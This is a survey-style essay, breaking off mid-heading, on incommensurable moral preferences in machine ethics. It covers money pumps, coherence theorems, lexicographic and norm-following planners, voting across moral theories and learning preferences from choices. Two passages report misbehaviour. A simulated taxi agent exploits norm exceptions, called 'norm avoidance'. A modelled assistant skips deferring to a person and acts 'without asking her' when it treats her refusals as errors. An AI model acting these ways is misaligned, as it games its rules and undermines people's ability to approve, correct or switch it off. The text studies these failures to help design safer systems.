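*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) argues that a related conflict counts against incommensurability itself. Its example involves two people who could each become an artist or a banker, but two flooded houses with a man in each work just as well. Suppose that being carried out (A) and being helped upstairs (B) are incommensurable for each man, and that a helmet doesn't change this. The robots can follow either of two plans, which depend on the same coin toss.

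| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan 1 | A for the first man, B for the second | B for the first man, A for the second |
| Plan 2 | A+ for both | B for both |

Under plan 1, each man has an even chance of A or B. Under plan 2, each has an even chance of A+ or B, which is clearly better for him. Plan 2 is therefore better overall, by a principle Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. Under this principle, one lottery is better overall than another if everybody has the same chance of existing in both, and the first gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one.

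But plan 1 always ends with one man carried out and the other upstairs, while plan 2 ends with both carried out or both upstairs. If A and B are incommensurable, neither result of plan 2 seems better than either result of plan 1. Under the principle of Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. So plan 2 is not better, which is a contradiction.

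The argument by Tarsney and colleagues also assumes, among other things, that replacing one man's rescue with an incommensurable one makes the overall results incommensurable. These assumptions are hard to reject in this example. The argument still works if B is replaced by never existing, so it also threatens the view that some populations of different sizes are unranked, a view Eckersley recommends for AI systems.

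The sealed boxes alone don't create this conflict. Negative Dominance allows the left box to be better, because the left box could contain A+, which is better than the A that could be in the right box. Negative Dominance is therefore weaker than the principle Bales, Cohen and Handfield use, and so harder to give up.

Even so, Negative Dominance has plausible counterexamples. Francis and Gustafsson imagine a choice between a job offer with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone can reasonably prefer the certain package because it is better than the gamble's average on both counts, without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible packages. The coin toss that beats the compromise D fits the same pattern, and so do the two plans. Across the two houses, plan 2 has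 an expected total of 8 on protection and 5 on consent, and plan 1 has 7 and 5.

Tarsney and colleagues themselves think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural reply for people who believe in incommensurability. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle. On every acceptable complete ranking, some outcome of the better lottery must beat some outcome of the other, but it needn't be the same outcome on each ranking. Plan 2 passes this test because, if we add up the scores in both houses, carrying both men out in helmets beats plan 1 at any weight on protection above 3/8, and helping both men upstairs beats it at any weight below 1/2. This reply suits the vagueness view especially well, since on that view it is definite that some outcome of plan 2 is better, but indefinite which one.

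One could reject Personal Good instead. Suppose a coin toss will give two people either 1 unit of welfare each or nothing each. An egalitarian may prefer this to a toss that decides which of them gets slightly more than 1 unit while the other gets nothing, although the second toss gives each person a better prospect. Tarsney and colleagues also show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict in some infinite cases even if every outcome is ranked. At least one of the principles therefore seems to have exceptions that don't depend on incommensurability.

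The argument does not rule out incommensurability, but it limits what defenders of incommensurability can say about risk. The principle that permits the robot to take the right box implies Negative Dominance, so anyone who rejects Negative Dominance to keep incommensurability must also reject that principle. They then have no reason left to resist Hare's verdict.

### Trading down

Choices over time create a different problem. As the last section mentioned, a robot that tosses coins between unranked plans can switch from A+ to B and then from B to A, losing the helmet. Each swap is permissible on its own, but together they leave the robot with a plan worse than its original. If it then spends a minute fetching the helmet, it is back where it started but a minute late, and the series can begin again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same series with careers, in which a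 person ends up paying to return to the career she had at the start.

The stamp collector with cyclic preferences wanted to make every trade, whereas the robot's preferences only permit each swap, so the robot might lose the helmet but doesn't have to. Francis and Gustafsson note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Here, the extra assumption is that the robot will accept an unranked swap regardless of what it has already given up.

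John Broome thinks an agent who endorses both swaps at once is in a "puzzling condition". His view that incommensurability is vagueness can explain why. Swapping A+ for B makes sense only if the weight on protection is 3/7 or less, and swapping B for A only if it is 1/2 or more. At least one of the swaps is therefore a mistake at every weight, though we may not know which.

The encyclopedia also reports Nien-hê Hsieh's reply that constant switching defeats the purpose of the options. A career takes commitment, so somebody who keeps changing careers hasn't really chosen any of them. This reply works once a rescue is under way, because a man whom the robot carries halfway out and then takes back upstairs is worse off than under either plan, but it doesn't work while the robot is still outside and can revise its plan without making anyone worse off.

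### Remembering what was turned down

Broome's solution is that a person who chooses a legal career over a musical one has also chosen the legal career over every worse musical career. For a machine, this suggests a rule that depends on history: never switch to an option worse than one it has already turned down. Giving up a plan counts as turning it down. After swapping A+ for B, the robot would refuse A but could still go back to A+.

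If the robot's preferences are transitive and don't change, and it can always keep its current plan, this rule prevents it from ever ending up with something worse than an option it turned down. Suppose its current plan is not worse than anything it has turned down so far. The rule stops it from switching to a plan that is worse than one of those options. The only other danger is that it turns down an offer better than its current plan. It would do so only if the offer were worse than some option it had turned down earlier. But then, by transitivity, the current plan would also be worse than that option, contradicting the assumption. The rule works without the robot having to foresee any offers.

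The drawback is that what the robot may do depends on the options it has already turned down as well as on its current situation. Suppose two robots are outside identical houses, both planning to help the man upstairs. The first gave up A+ to get there, and the second never had a helmet. The second may switch to A but the first may not, although the men face the same prospects. It would be hard to explain this difference to either man. The robot also needs a record of what it has turned down, and that record has to survive a restart or a handover to another machine.

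The rule can also do harm if the robot applies it rigidly when circumstances change. Suppose the stairs collapse after the robot has given up A+ for B, and the helmet is now out of reach. The robot can only carry the man out without the helmet (A) or leave a radio on the doorstep (C). The rule forbids A because it is worse than A+, but it allows C, which dominance doesn't rank against A+. So the robot must leave the radio, only because it gave up A+ earlier. Similarly, if rising water lowered B's scores to (1, 1), A would dominate B, but the rule would still forbid switching to A.

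A sensible fix is to apply the rule only when the robot can keep its current plan and the new plan isn't better. This restriction makes no difference while preferences don't change and the current plan stays available, because the rule then never blocks an improvement.

Broome also allows people to change their minds, as long as they repudiate the earlier choice. If a robot could repudiate earlier choices at any time, the original problem would return. A designer could require new information, or a person's approval, before the robot deletes anything from its record.

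### Do coherence theorems require completeness?

A common argument about advanced AI is that an agent whose behaviour doesn't maximise expected utility will accept avoidable losses, and that capable systems will therefore come to have complete and transitive preferences. Its proponents often appeal to "coherence theorems", a loose name for the results behind expected utility theory.

The standard expected utility theorem assumes completeness, so it can't establish it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that without this assumption, the remaining conditions yield a set of utility functions instead of one. The case for completeness therefore has to come from something like the trading argument. Gustafsson has developed money-pump arguments of this kind, and the dispute is about their extra assumptions. An agent that follows the history rule rejects the assumption that past choices don't matter,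 so it avoids the loss without ranking A against B.

An agent can avoid losses of this kind without behaving as if its preferences were complete. A defender of completeness could reply that the rule completes the agent's preferences in practice, since a robot that swaps A+ for B and then refuses A behaves just like one with a low weight on protection. But the rule also permits series of choices that no complete and transitive ranking would permit. Suppose that after swapping A+ for B, the robot can exchange B for either A+ or B+. The rule allows it to take A+. A complete and transitive ranking that permitted both swaps would put B at least as high as A+ and A+ at least as high as B+, which is impossible because B+ is better than B. If the swaps are free, the robot has its original plan again and has lost nothing.

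A complete ranking would still be simpler, since a robot with one fixed weight needs no record of its past choices. An engineer who cared only about reliability might reasonably prefer it, and training might push AI systems toward it because it takes fewer resources. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues instead that an AI assistant should allow for gaps in the preferences of the person it helps. The coherence theorems don't establish which design is better. The rescue robot would have to either keep a record of its past choices or act on a ranking of force against consent that nobody has justified.

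## How are moral rankings applied to plans when outcomes or moral theories are uncertain?

Most rescues take several steps, so a robot has to compare whole plans, not just single actions. The outcome of a plan may be uncertain, and the robot's designers may not know which moral theory should rank the outcomes. The simplest planners apply a single moral principle and treat every plan as having a known outcome.

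### Principles that filter plans

*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats a moral principle as a function that takes the available plans and returns the permissible ones. This is like a choice function, except that it may return no plans. In the paper's example, a fire has just started on the top floor of an office building. A robot can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, in different combinations and orders. Employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows until the robot puts out the fire.

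Limarga and colleagues formalise five principles:

- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no other plan has a better final state.
- Hedonism, as they define it, permits any plan that leaves things better than they were at the start.
- No New Harm forbids plans that end with a harm that was absent at the start.
- Remove Harm forbids plans that end with a harm that was already present at the start.
- Harm Avoidance forbids both kinds of plan.

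The three harm principles excuse a harm if every available plan ends with it. What they permit depends on which harms the designer lists.

| Harms listed | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries | Plans that start with evacuation | All plans | Plans that start with evacuation |
| Fire damage | All plans | Plans that start with putting out the fire | Plans that start with putting out the fire |
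| Both, equally | Plans that start with evacuation | Plans that start with putting out the fire | None |

In the last row, Harm Avoidance requires the robot to do two different things first. The excuse for unavoidable harms doesn't resolve this conflict, because the robot can avoid either harm, but not both.

Of the five principles, only utilitarianism always returns a plan, but it requires a number for how good each final state is. Limarga and colleagues admit that comparing injured people with a burning building is not straightforward. Hedonism returns no plan in any version of the example, because no plan ends in a better state than the robot's starting state.

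Limarga and colleagues solve the problem by ranking safety above fire damage. They apply utilitarianism first to safety and then, among the remaining plans, to fire damage, so the robot evacuates people before putting out the fire. The same approach works for Harm Avoidance. Every plan that starts with evacuation involves some fire damage, so that damage is permissible under the principle.

This also means that removing some plans can make an impermissible plan permissible. Limarga and colleagues prove that this can happen under all three harm principles, even when only impermissible plans are removed. So if an engineer discards some plans before the moral check to save computing time, the check could approve a plan that it would have rejected on the full list.

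Under each of the five principles, any two plans with the same final state also get the same verdict. If the robot gets everyone out by lying, the lie affects the verdict only if the final state records it.

### When one reward is not enough

The standard model for planning with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action, which leads to one of several next states with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step also earns a reward, a number for how good that step was. A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every state. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay.

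*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a case in which no single reward can represent an agent's preferences. Under this condition, called "Safety First", one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

Even a very large penalty for a bad outcome won't make a robot that maximises expected reward refuse every risk of it. Suppose drowning loses a million points, a slow rescue earns 0 and a quick rescue earns 1. The robot will still accept a one in two million chance of drowning for the quick rescue, because the risk lowers its expected reward by only about half a point. A larger penalty reduces the risk it will accept, but never to zero.

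Safety First violates the continuity condition of expected utility theory. In the form used here, continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. In this case, p is the quick rescue, q is the slow rescue and r is drowning. Under Safety First, any mixture with some chance of drowning is worse than the slow rescue. The only mixture with no such chance is the quick rescue itself, which is better than the slow one, so no mixture is exactly as good.

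Hausner proved in 1954 that if we drop continuity but keep completeness, transitivity and independence, each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the agent compares the expected lists lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues show that under Safety First, with continuity still holding among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. The agent first compares plans by their probability of staying safe, then breaks ties by the expected reward if it does stay safe.

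The result extends to Markov decision processes if past events don't change the agent's preferences about the future. If the process is finite and the designer discounts every number in the list, there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state and doesn't need to randomise or remember the past. The agent can find it as in an ordinary decision process, by choosing the action with the best expected list in each state.

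This theorem as stated covers Safety First, the case that motivates it, only if the designer lets later accidents count for less. But Safety First does not discount safety over time, because a drowning is equally bad whenever it happens.

Many engineers handle safety with a fixed constraint instead, such as a maximum level of risk. Suppose the robot can take a 2-minute route with a 10% chance that the man drowns, or a 10-minute route with no risk.

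| Method | Rule | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Minimise minutes plus λ times the risk | Takes the fast route if λ is below 80, and the slow route if it is above 80 |
| Constraint | Minimise expected minutes with a risk of at most 5% | Tosses a fair coin between the routes |
| Lexicographic | Minimise risk, then minutes | Takes the slow route |

The coin toss brings the average risk to exactly 5% and cuts the average time to 6 minutes. The best policy under a constraint may also depend on where the agent starts. A risk limit of zero would lead to the slow route, as the lexicographic rule does. But if the slow route had a 1% risk, no route would meet that limit, while the lexicographic rule would still lead to the slow route.

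Under the lexicographic rule, a difference in risk could decide between plans even if it is far smaller than the error in the estimated probabilities. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

### Priorities that change with context

A fixed order of objectives may be wrong for part of a task. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) assigns each state a context and each context its own order of objectives. In one test case, an underwater robot collects a chemical sample. Its first priority is avoiding damage near coral, saving its battery in strong currents, and delivering the sample elsewhere.

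Switching between orders can make an agent go in circles, even though each order is complete and transitive. Suppose a taxi's policy for ordinary streets sends it along a short cut with potholes, and its policy for rough roads sends it back to the ordinary street. It will never arrive. Rustagi and colleagues prevent this in four steps:

1. Compute a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere.
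2. Merge these policies by using, in each state, the action for that state's context.
3. Check whether the agent can reach its goal from every state.
4. If it can't, recompute the policies for the less important contexts, keeping the actions for the more important ones fixed. Include more contexts until every state has a path to the goal.

The method was tested in three simulated settings, with 100 trials in each of five versions. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent reached its goal.

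| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged policies without step 4 | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| Full method, contexts known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full method, contexts learned from ten demonstrations | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

Rustagi and colleagues also ran a small wheeled robot through an indoor version of the warehouse task. The robot did well on all objectives with step 4 but failed to reach the goal without it.

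The method provably leaves a path to the goal from every state whenever a policy that does so exists, so the result in the middle row is less impressive than it looks. The last row is more informative. The taxi's results varied widely because the agent applies the wrong priorities when it misjudges its context.

The priorities can also be questionable. In the paper's opening example, a car in a construction zone ranks avoiding uneven surfaces above pedestrian safety. If this is taken literally as a strict priority, a slightly smoother ride would outweigh any danger to a pedestrian. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the ethical problem of choosing the orders.

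### An agent that learns to follow norms

Priorities can also guide an agent that doesn't know the probabilities in advance and learns by trial and error. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on an earlier design by Neufeld in which the agent learns the expected number of norm violations and the expected reward for every action in every state. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward.

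During training, a separate program decides which norms apply by combining arguments from stakeholders. In one example, a norm forbids a self-driving taxi from stopping on the road. The taxi company supplies an exception for taxis, but the police supply an argument that defeats this exception when a parking spot is nearby. The taxi then detects a customer near such a spot in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

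| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. If Alcaraz had subtracted a penalty for each violation, a large enough reward could have outweighed the penalty.

Alcaraz trained the agent for two million steps in a simulated town on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent then earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. In a version with no penalty for delay before the pick-up, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points, again with no violations. It waited until evening, when an exception to the speed limit allowed it to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". The agent's ranking doesn't penalise it because the ranking counts only violations, and using an exception isn't a violation.

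Strict priority can also be too rigid here, so Alcaraz tests a tolerance margin. The agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within the margin of the lowest, then picks the one with the highest reward. In one test, a tolerance of one violation led the taxi to cut across a pavement for a greater reward. The margin can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose it is 0.3, and the taxi can drive in three ways:

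| Driving style | Expected violations | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Brisk | 0.2 | 15 |
| Hasty | 0.4 | 20 |

When all three driving styles are available, hasty driving is outside the margin, so the taxi drives briskly. If careful driving becomes impossible, the lowest expected number of violations rises to 0.2, which brings hasty driving within the margin, so the taxi drives hastily. This violates property α, because brisk driving is chosen from all three styles but not from the two that remain when careful driving is removed. Pairwise comparisons also form a cycle, in which hasty beats brisk, brisk beats careful and careful beats hasty.

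### Weighing several moral theories

All of these planners take the moral ranking as given. If the designers are unsure which moral theory is right, they can assign each theory a credence, which is their probability that it is correct. A common proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the case for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is

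EC(x) = the sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory) × (choiceworthiness of x on that theory).

Some choices under moral uncertainty can be made without numbers. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether harming animals is wrong. If nothing else is at stake, not eating meat is the safer choice because it avoids a possible wrong.

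The flooded house example does require them. Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that values only protection and 0.4 in a theory that values only consent. If they use the robot's scores as choiceworthiness, the totals are the same as in a weighted sum with a weight of 0.6 on protection: 3.4 for carrying the man out (A), 2.8 for helping him upstairs (B) and 1.8 for leaving a radio (C). But here 0.6 measures confidence in a theory rather than the importance of a value.

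A weighted sum depends on the scales of the scores, so one point has to mean the same in both theories. Doubling the consent theory's scores wouldn't change what the theory implies about consent, but A would then get 3.8 and B 4.4, so the robot would help the man upstairs instead. Neither theory determines how its points compare with the other's. Some theories provide no points because they only classify actions as permissible or impermissible.

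### Letting theories vote

A voting rule can avoid this problem by using only each theory's ranking. William MacAskill proposed the Borda count, in which, under each theory, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. The designers multiply these points by their credence in the theory and add the results across theories.

| Option | Protection theory (0.6) | Consent theory (0.4) | Total |
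| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, carry him out | 2 points | 0 points | 1.2 |
| B, help him upstairs | 1 point | 2 points | 1.4 |
| C, leave a radio | 0 points | 1 point | 0.4 |

B wins because it does reasonably well on both theories, whereas A comes last on one. The "my favourite theory" rule, which follows whichever theory has the highest credence, would select A.

But B wins only if C, the radio, is an option. Without C, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even though both theories rank C below B. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, and somebody who controls the list of options could use this to change the result. Because the count doesn't use a common scale, it also gives a theory the same influence whether that theory treats a difference as trivial or enormous.

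*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* tests Borda voting on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers used the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas. They defined six principles:

- save the most lives, including animals
- save the most human lives
- save the most years of human life
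- sacrifice the passengers and not the pedestrians
- sacrifice the passengers if possible, and otherwise don't swerve
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* estimated people's credence in each of six principles from how often their choices followed it. The researchers then gave the principles seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates, in proportion to these credences. The parliament voted on each dilemma by Borda count, by majority and by "my favourite theory", and the researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. The paper concludes that Borda voting appears effective on average. However, the results varied greatly between dilemmas and depended heavily on how the researchers had formulated the principles.

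The test is also a weak one for Borda voting in particular. Each dilemma had only two options, so the delegates had no longer ranking to express. The main difference from a majority vote was that a delegate could give zero points to both options when a principle didn't apply. The way the researchers divided up the principles matters too. Three of the six are versions of utilitarianism, and a choice that saves the most people often follows all three, so this family of views gets more seats than it would as a single principle. (Whether the public's answers should settle moral questions at all is a matter for the next section.)

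### Hypothetical retrospection

Another approach is to ask whether you could still defend a decision however it turned out. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this hypothetical retrospection. In his example, you can either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. You should toss the coin, because even if you lose and get nothing, you can say the chance was worth taking. If you take the apple, you can later be criticised for passing up a good chance of something much better.

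Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. It works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, form the argument that the action was acceptable even though it led to that outcome.
3. Look for attacks between arguments for different actions. On a given theory, one argument attacks another if its outcome is better and its action also had better prospects. For a utilitarian theory, "better prospects" means higher expected utility. For a theory that forbids something, it means a lower probability of a violation.
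4. Add up the probabilities of each action's unattacked outcomes. This total is the action's acceptability, and the program selects the action with the highest.

The second condition in step 3 protects the unlucky gambler. The apple is better than nothing, but taking it had worse prospects than tossing the coin, so the attack fails.

With a single utilitarian theory and one scale of utility, this procedure gives the same answer as maximising expected utility, apart from ties. No argument can attack the action with the highest expected utility, because no other action had better prospects. Every other action can be attacked through an outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action. It must have at least one such outcome, or its expected utility couldn't be lower. The procedure therefore adds something new only when there are several theories, or when some values count as immeasurably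 greater than others.

Kolker and colleagues applied the method to a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system has data showing that all the other students borrowed a particular book. Recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it uses the other students' data without their consent. If only passing matters, the system recommends the book. They then add a rule against misusing data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks this rule, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Not recommending it has an acceptability of 0.3, because only the 70% chance that the student fails is open to attack. The system therefore doesn't recommend the book.

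The program can combine a theory that scores outcomes with one that only forbids things. According to Kolker and colleagues, an earlier voting system by Ecoffet and Lehman had difficulty with this combination. But the program does this by ignoring how serious each objection is. It would have kept quiet even if the student had only a 1% chance of passing without the book, because 0.01 is still more than 0. Even a minor rule therefore comes close to vetoing any action that is certain to break it.

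### Planning with several theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single actions to policies. Its "multi-moral" Markov decision process stores the kind of information each theory uses, such as a utility or a record of whether someone has stolen. Designers can rank some theories above others or give them equal rank. An attack on a policy fails if a higher-ranked theory favours that policy.

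The example is again Hal, who needs insulin and could take some from Carla. In a simple version, his delivery arrives in two hours, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. The designers give equal rank to a utilitarian theory that counts deaths and a theory that forbids stealing.

| | Wait | Take the insulin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that Hal survives | 16% | 75% |
| Expected number of deaths | 0.84 | 0.5 |
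| Steals | Never | Always |
| Non-acceptability | 0.84 | 1.0 |

A plan's non-acceptability is the probability that its outcome is open to attack, so lower is better. If Hal waits, the utilitarian theory supports an attack on every outcome in which he dies, so non-acceptability is 84%. If he takes the insulin, the rule against stealing supports an attack on every outcome, so non-acceptability is 100%. The method therefore favours waiting, though this makes Hal much more likely to die. It doesn't need an explicit exchange rate between theft and death, but in effect it applies one by ranking a certain theft as worse than an 84% chance of death.

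The definition of non-acceptability also needs clarifying. The figures above fit the paper's verbal definition, but the paper's formula multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it. Waiting has three possible outcomes, and each attacks every outcome of stealing, so the formula gives stealing a score of 3.0. The answer is the same here, but in other cases a designer could change a policy's score just by describing a rival policy's outcomes in more detail.

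The planner first compares the policies' expected results under every moral theory and discards any policy that another dominates. It then applies hypothetical retrospection to the rest. Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version of the story, with 200 minutes until the delivery and a decision every ten minutes. Hal may get caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for the insulin. Carla may die without the insulin.

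| Theories and their ranks | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal | Takes the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Takes the insulin | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and no stealing, all equal | Takes the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and no stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Takes the insulin and leaves the larger payment | 0.147 |

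The second and third rows show the effect of strict priority. If Carla's welfare comes first, Hal must not expose her to any risk, but if his own welfare comes first, any chance of saving himself justifies the risk to her.

In the fourth row, Hal takes the insulin despite the rule against stealing, although the rule prevented this in the simple version. This is probably because he now often dies before he can take anything, so the policy has many outcomes without theft. It is odd that the rule has less force when Hal is more likely to die before he can steal.

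Kolker and colleagues suggest that compensation explains why non-acceptability is lower in the last row than in the fourth. But the last row also moves Carla's welfare to a lower rank, and in the first three rows that change alone reduced non-acceptability from 0.109 to 0. A fair test of compensation would keep her welfare at the same rank.

The planner can also handle goals that aren't moral. Kolker and colleagues imagine a system that manages a company's investments and keeps giving to charity until the company is bankrupt. To prevent this, they set a budget and discard policies whose expected cost exceeds it. They let the policy depend on the time as well as the state, so that the system can donate for a while and then return to its ordinary work. They exclude policies that randomise, partly because they think randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions.

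This method selects the least objectionable policy within the budget, so unlike Harm Avoidance, it always returns a policy if at least one is within the budget. In the tests it took 44 to 59 milliseconds on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and the program must compare arguments from all of them. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

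## What is lost when moral preferences are learned from people's choices?

Designers mostly supplied the moral rankings for the planners in the last section. The usual alternative is to show people pairs of options, record which one they choose, and fit a score to each option. Chatbot developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

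### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option x a score r(x) and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% probability, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In studies of moral choice, each score is often a weighted sum of the option's features, such as a patient's age and time on a waiting list.

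Because each option has only one score, the model assumes a complete and transitive ranking and treats every departure from it as noise. Suppose people split evenly between carrying the man out of the flooded house (A) and helping him upstairs (B), and choose carrying him out with a helmet (A+) over A 99% of the time. A and B then get the same score, so the model predicts that people will also choose A+ over B 99% of the time. If they still split evenly between A+ and B, no set of scores fits all three results.

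An even split between A and B could have at least four explanations:

- People are indifferent.
- They find the options incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily.
- They are unsure which is better, perhaps because they don't know how high the water will rise.
- Half of them firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B.

The model gives A and B equal scores in all four cases, but further questions can distinguish some of them. Indifferent people should choose A+ over B, and people with firm views should give the same answer when asked again. Incommensurability and uncertainty are harder to tell apart, because both can make a person waver and a helmet may not settle the choice in either case.

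### A forced choice can look like a mistake

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study what happens when people have to choose between incommensurable options in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They imagine a rational person with two utility functions, which could be protection and consent. When she has to rank options on which the two conflict, she weighs one against the other, but the weight varies slightly from one occasion to the next. They prove that a learner will see her as someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. The probability that she chooses x over y is approximately

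Φ(x's lead at her average weight ÷ (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τ measures how much her weight varies, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's leads on the two values.

Suppose her weight on protection averages 0.55 and τ is 0.1. A leads B by 3 points on protection and trails by 3 on consent, so its lead at her average weight is 0.3. The divisor is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which gives Φ(0.3/0.6) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, so she chooses A 69% of the time and B 31% of the time. She reverses herself only when the values conflict. Option C, leaving a radio on the doorstep, scores 1 point lower than B on both values, so the divisor is zero and she always chooses B over C.

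This matters for an assistant that has to decide when to defer to her. In the model, the assistant can carry out a new action, do nothing, or propose the action and let her approve it or switch the assistant off. Suppose the current plan is B and the assistant is considering A. The assistant is certain that A is worth 3.2 to her and B 2.9. Carrying out A at once gives 3.2, while deferring gives only about 3.1, because she will refuse A 31% of the time and the assistant treats each refusal as an error. It therefore uses force without asking her.

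Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a person seems to make errors in her choices, deferring to her is never the best action for an assistant that is certain about her utilities. Deferring can be best only if the assistant is uncertain about them, though uncertainty isn't always enough. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, an assistant that used only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

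If the person can also answer that two options are incomparable, the assistant can learn both of her utility functions and compare its own actions by dominance. No other action then dominates deferring to her if she is rational. But if she makes real mistakes and the assistant is certain about her utilities, some other action again dominates deferring. The extra answer keeps the assistant from mistaking incommensurability for error, but the assistant still has to represent its uncertainty about her utilities.

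The result also depends on the learner assuming a single utility function. A learner that allowed for two might infer them from the fact that she wavers between A and B but never between B and C. But it would need many comparisons to distinguish this from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which also predicts more wavering between A and B because their scores are closer together.

### Letting people flip a coin

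*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who can't decide are simply indifferent. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. One group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
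| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | Not offered |

If the coin flips expressed indifference, the people who chose them would split evenly when they had to pick a patient, and the more popular patient would get 77% of the votes. Discarding the coin flips gives 89%. The actual figure in the second group was 83%, and both estimates were statistically significantly different from it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient. Many people therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient without wanting that leaning to decide who got the kidney.

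Forced choices can make a slight leaning look like a strong preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need the same kidney and differ only in how much they drink, one having three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give the lighter drinker a much higher score, and an allocation system based on those scores would always give that patient the kidney.

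A second study compared several explanations for indecision, using 40 comparisons per person. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, 29 were best described by a model in which they flipped when the patients' scores were close, and 22 by one in which they flipped when both patients were strong candidates. Another 30 were best described by a neural network, which doesn't explain their indecision. No one was best described by a model in which people are indecisive unless one patient is better on every feature. Each model learned from only 20 of a person's answers, so these classifications are rough, but they suggest that people have different reasons for indecision and that whether one patient is better on every feature is a poor guide to which choices they find hard. The study didn't test a range of permissible weights, which would be a better model of incommensurability.

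### Asking the same question again

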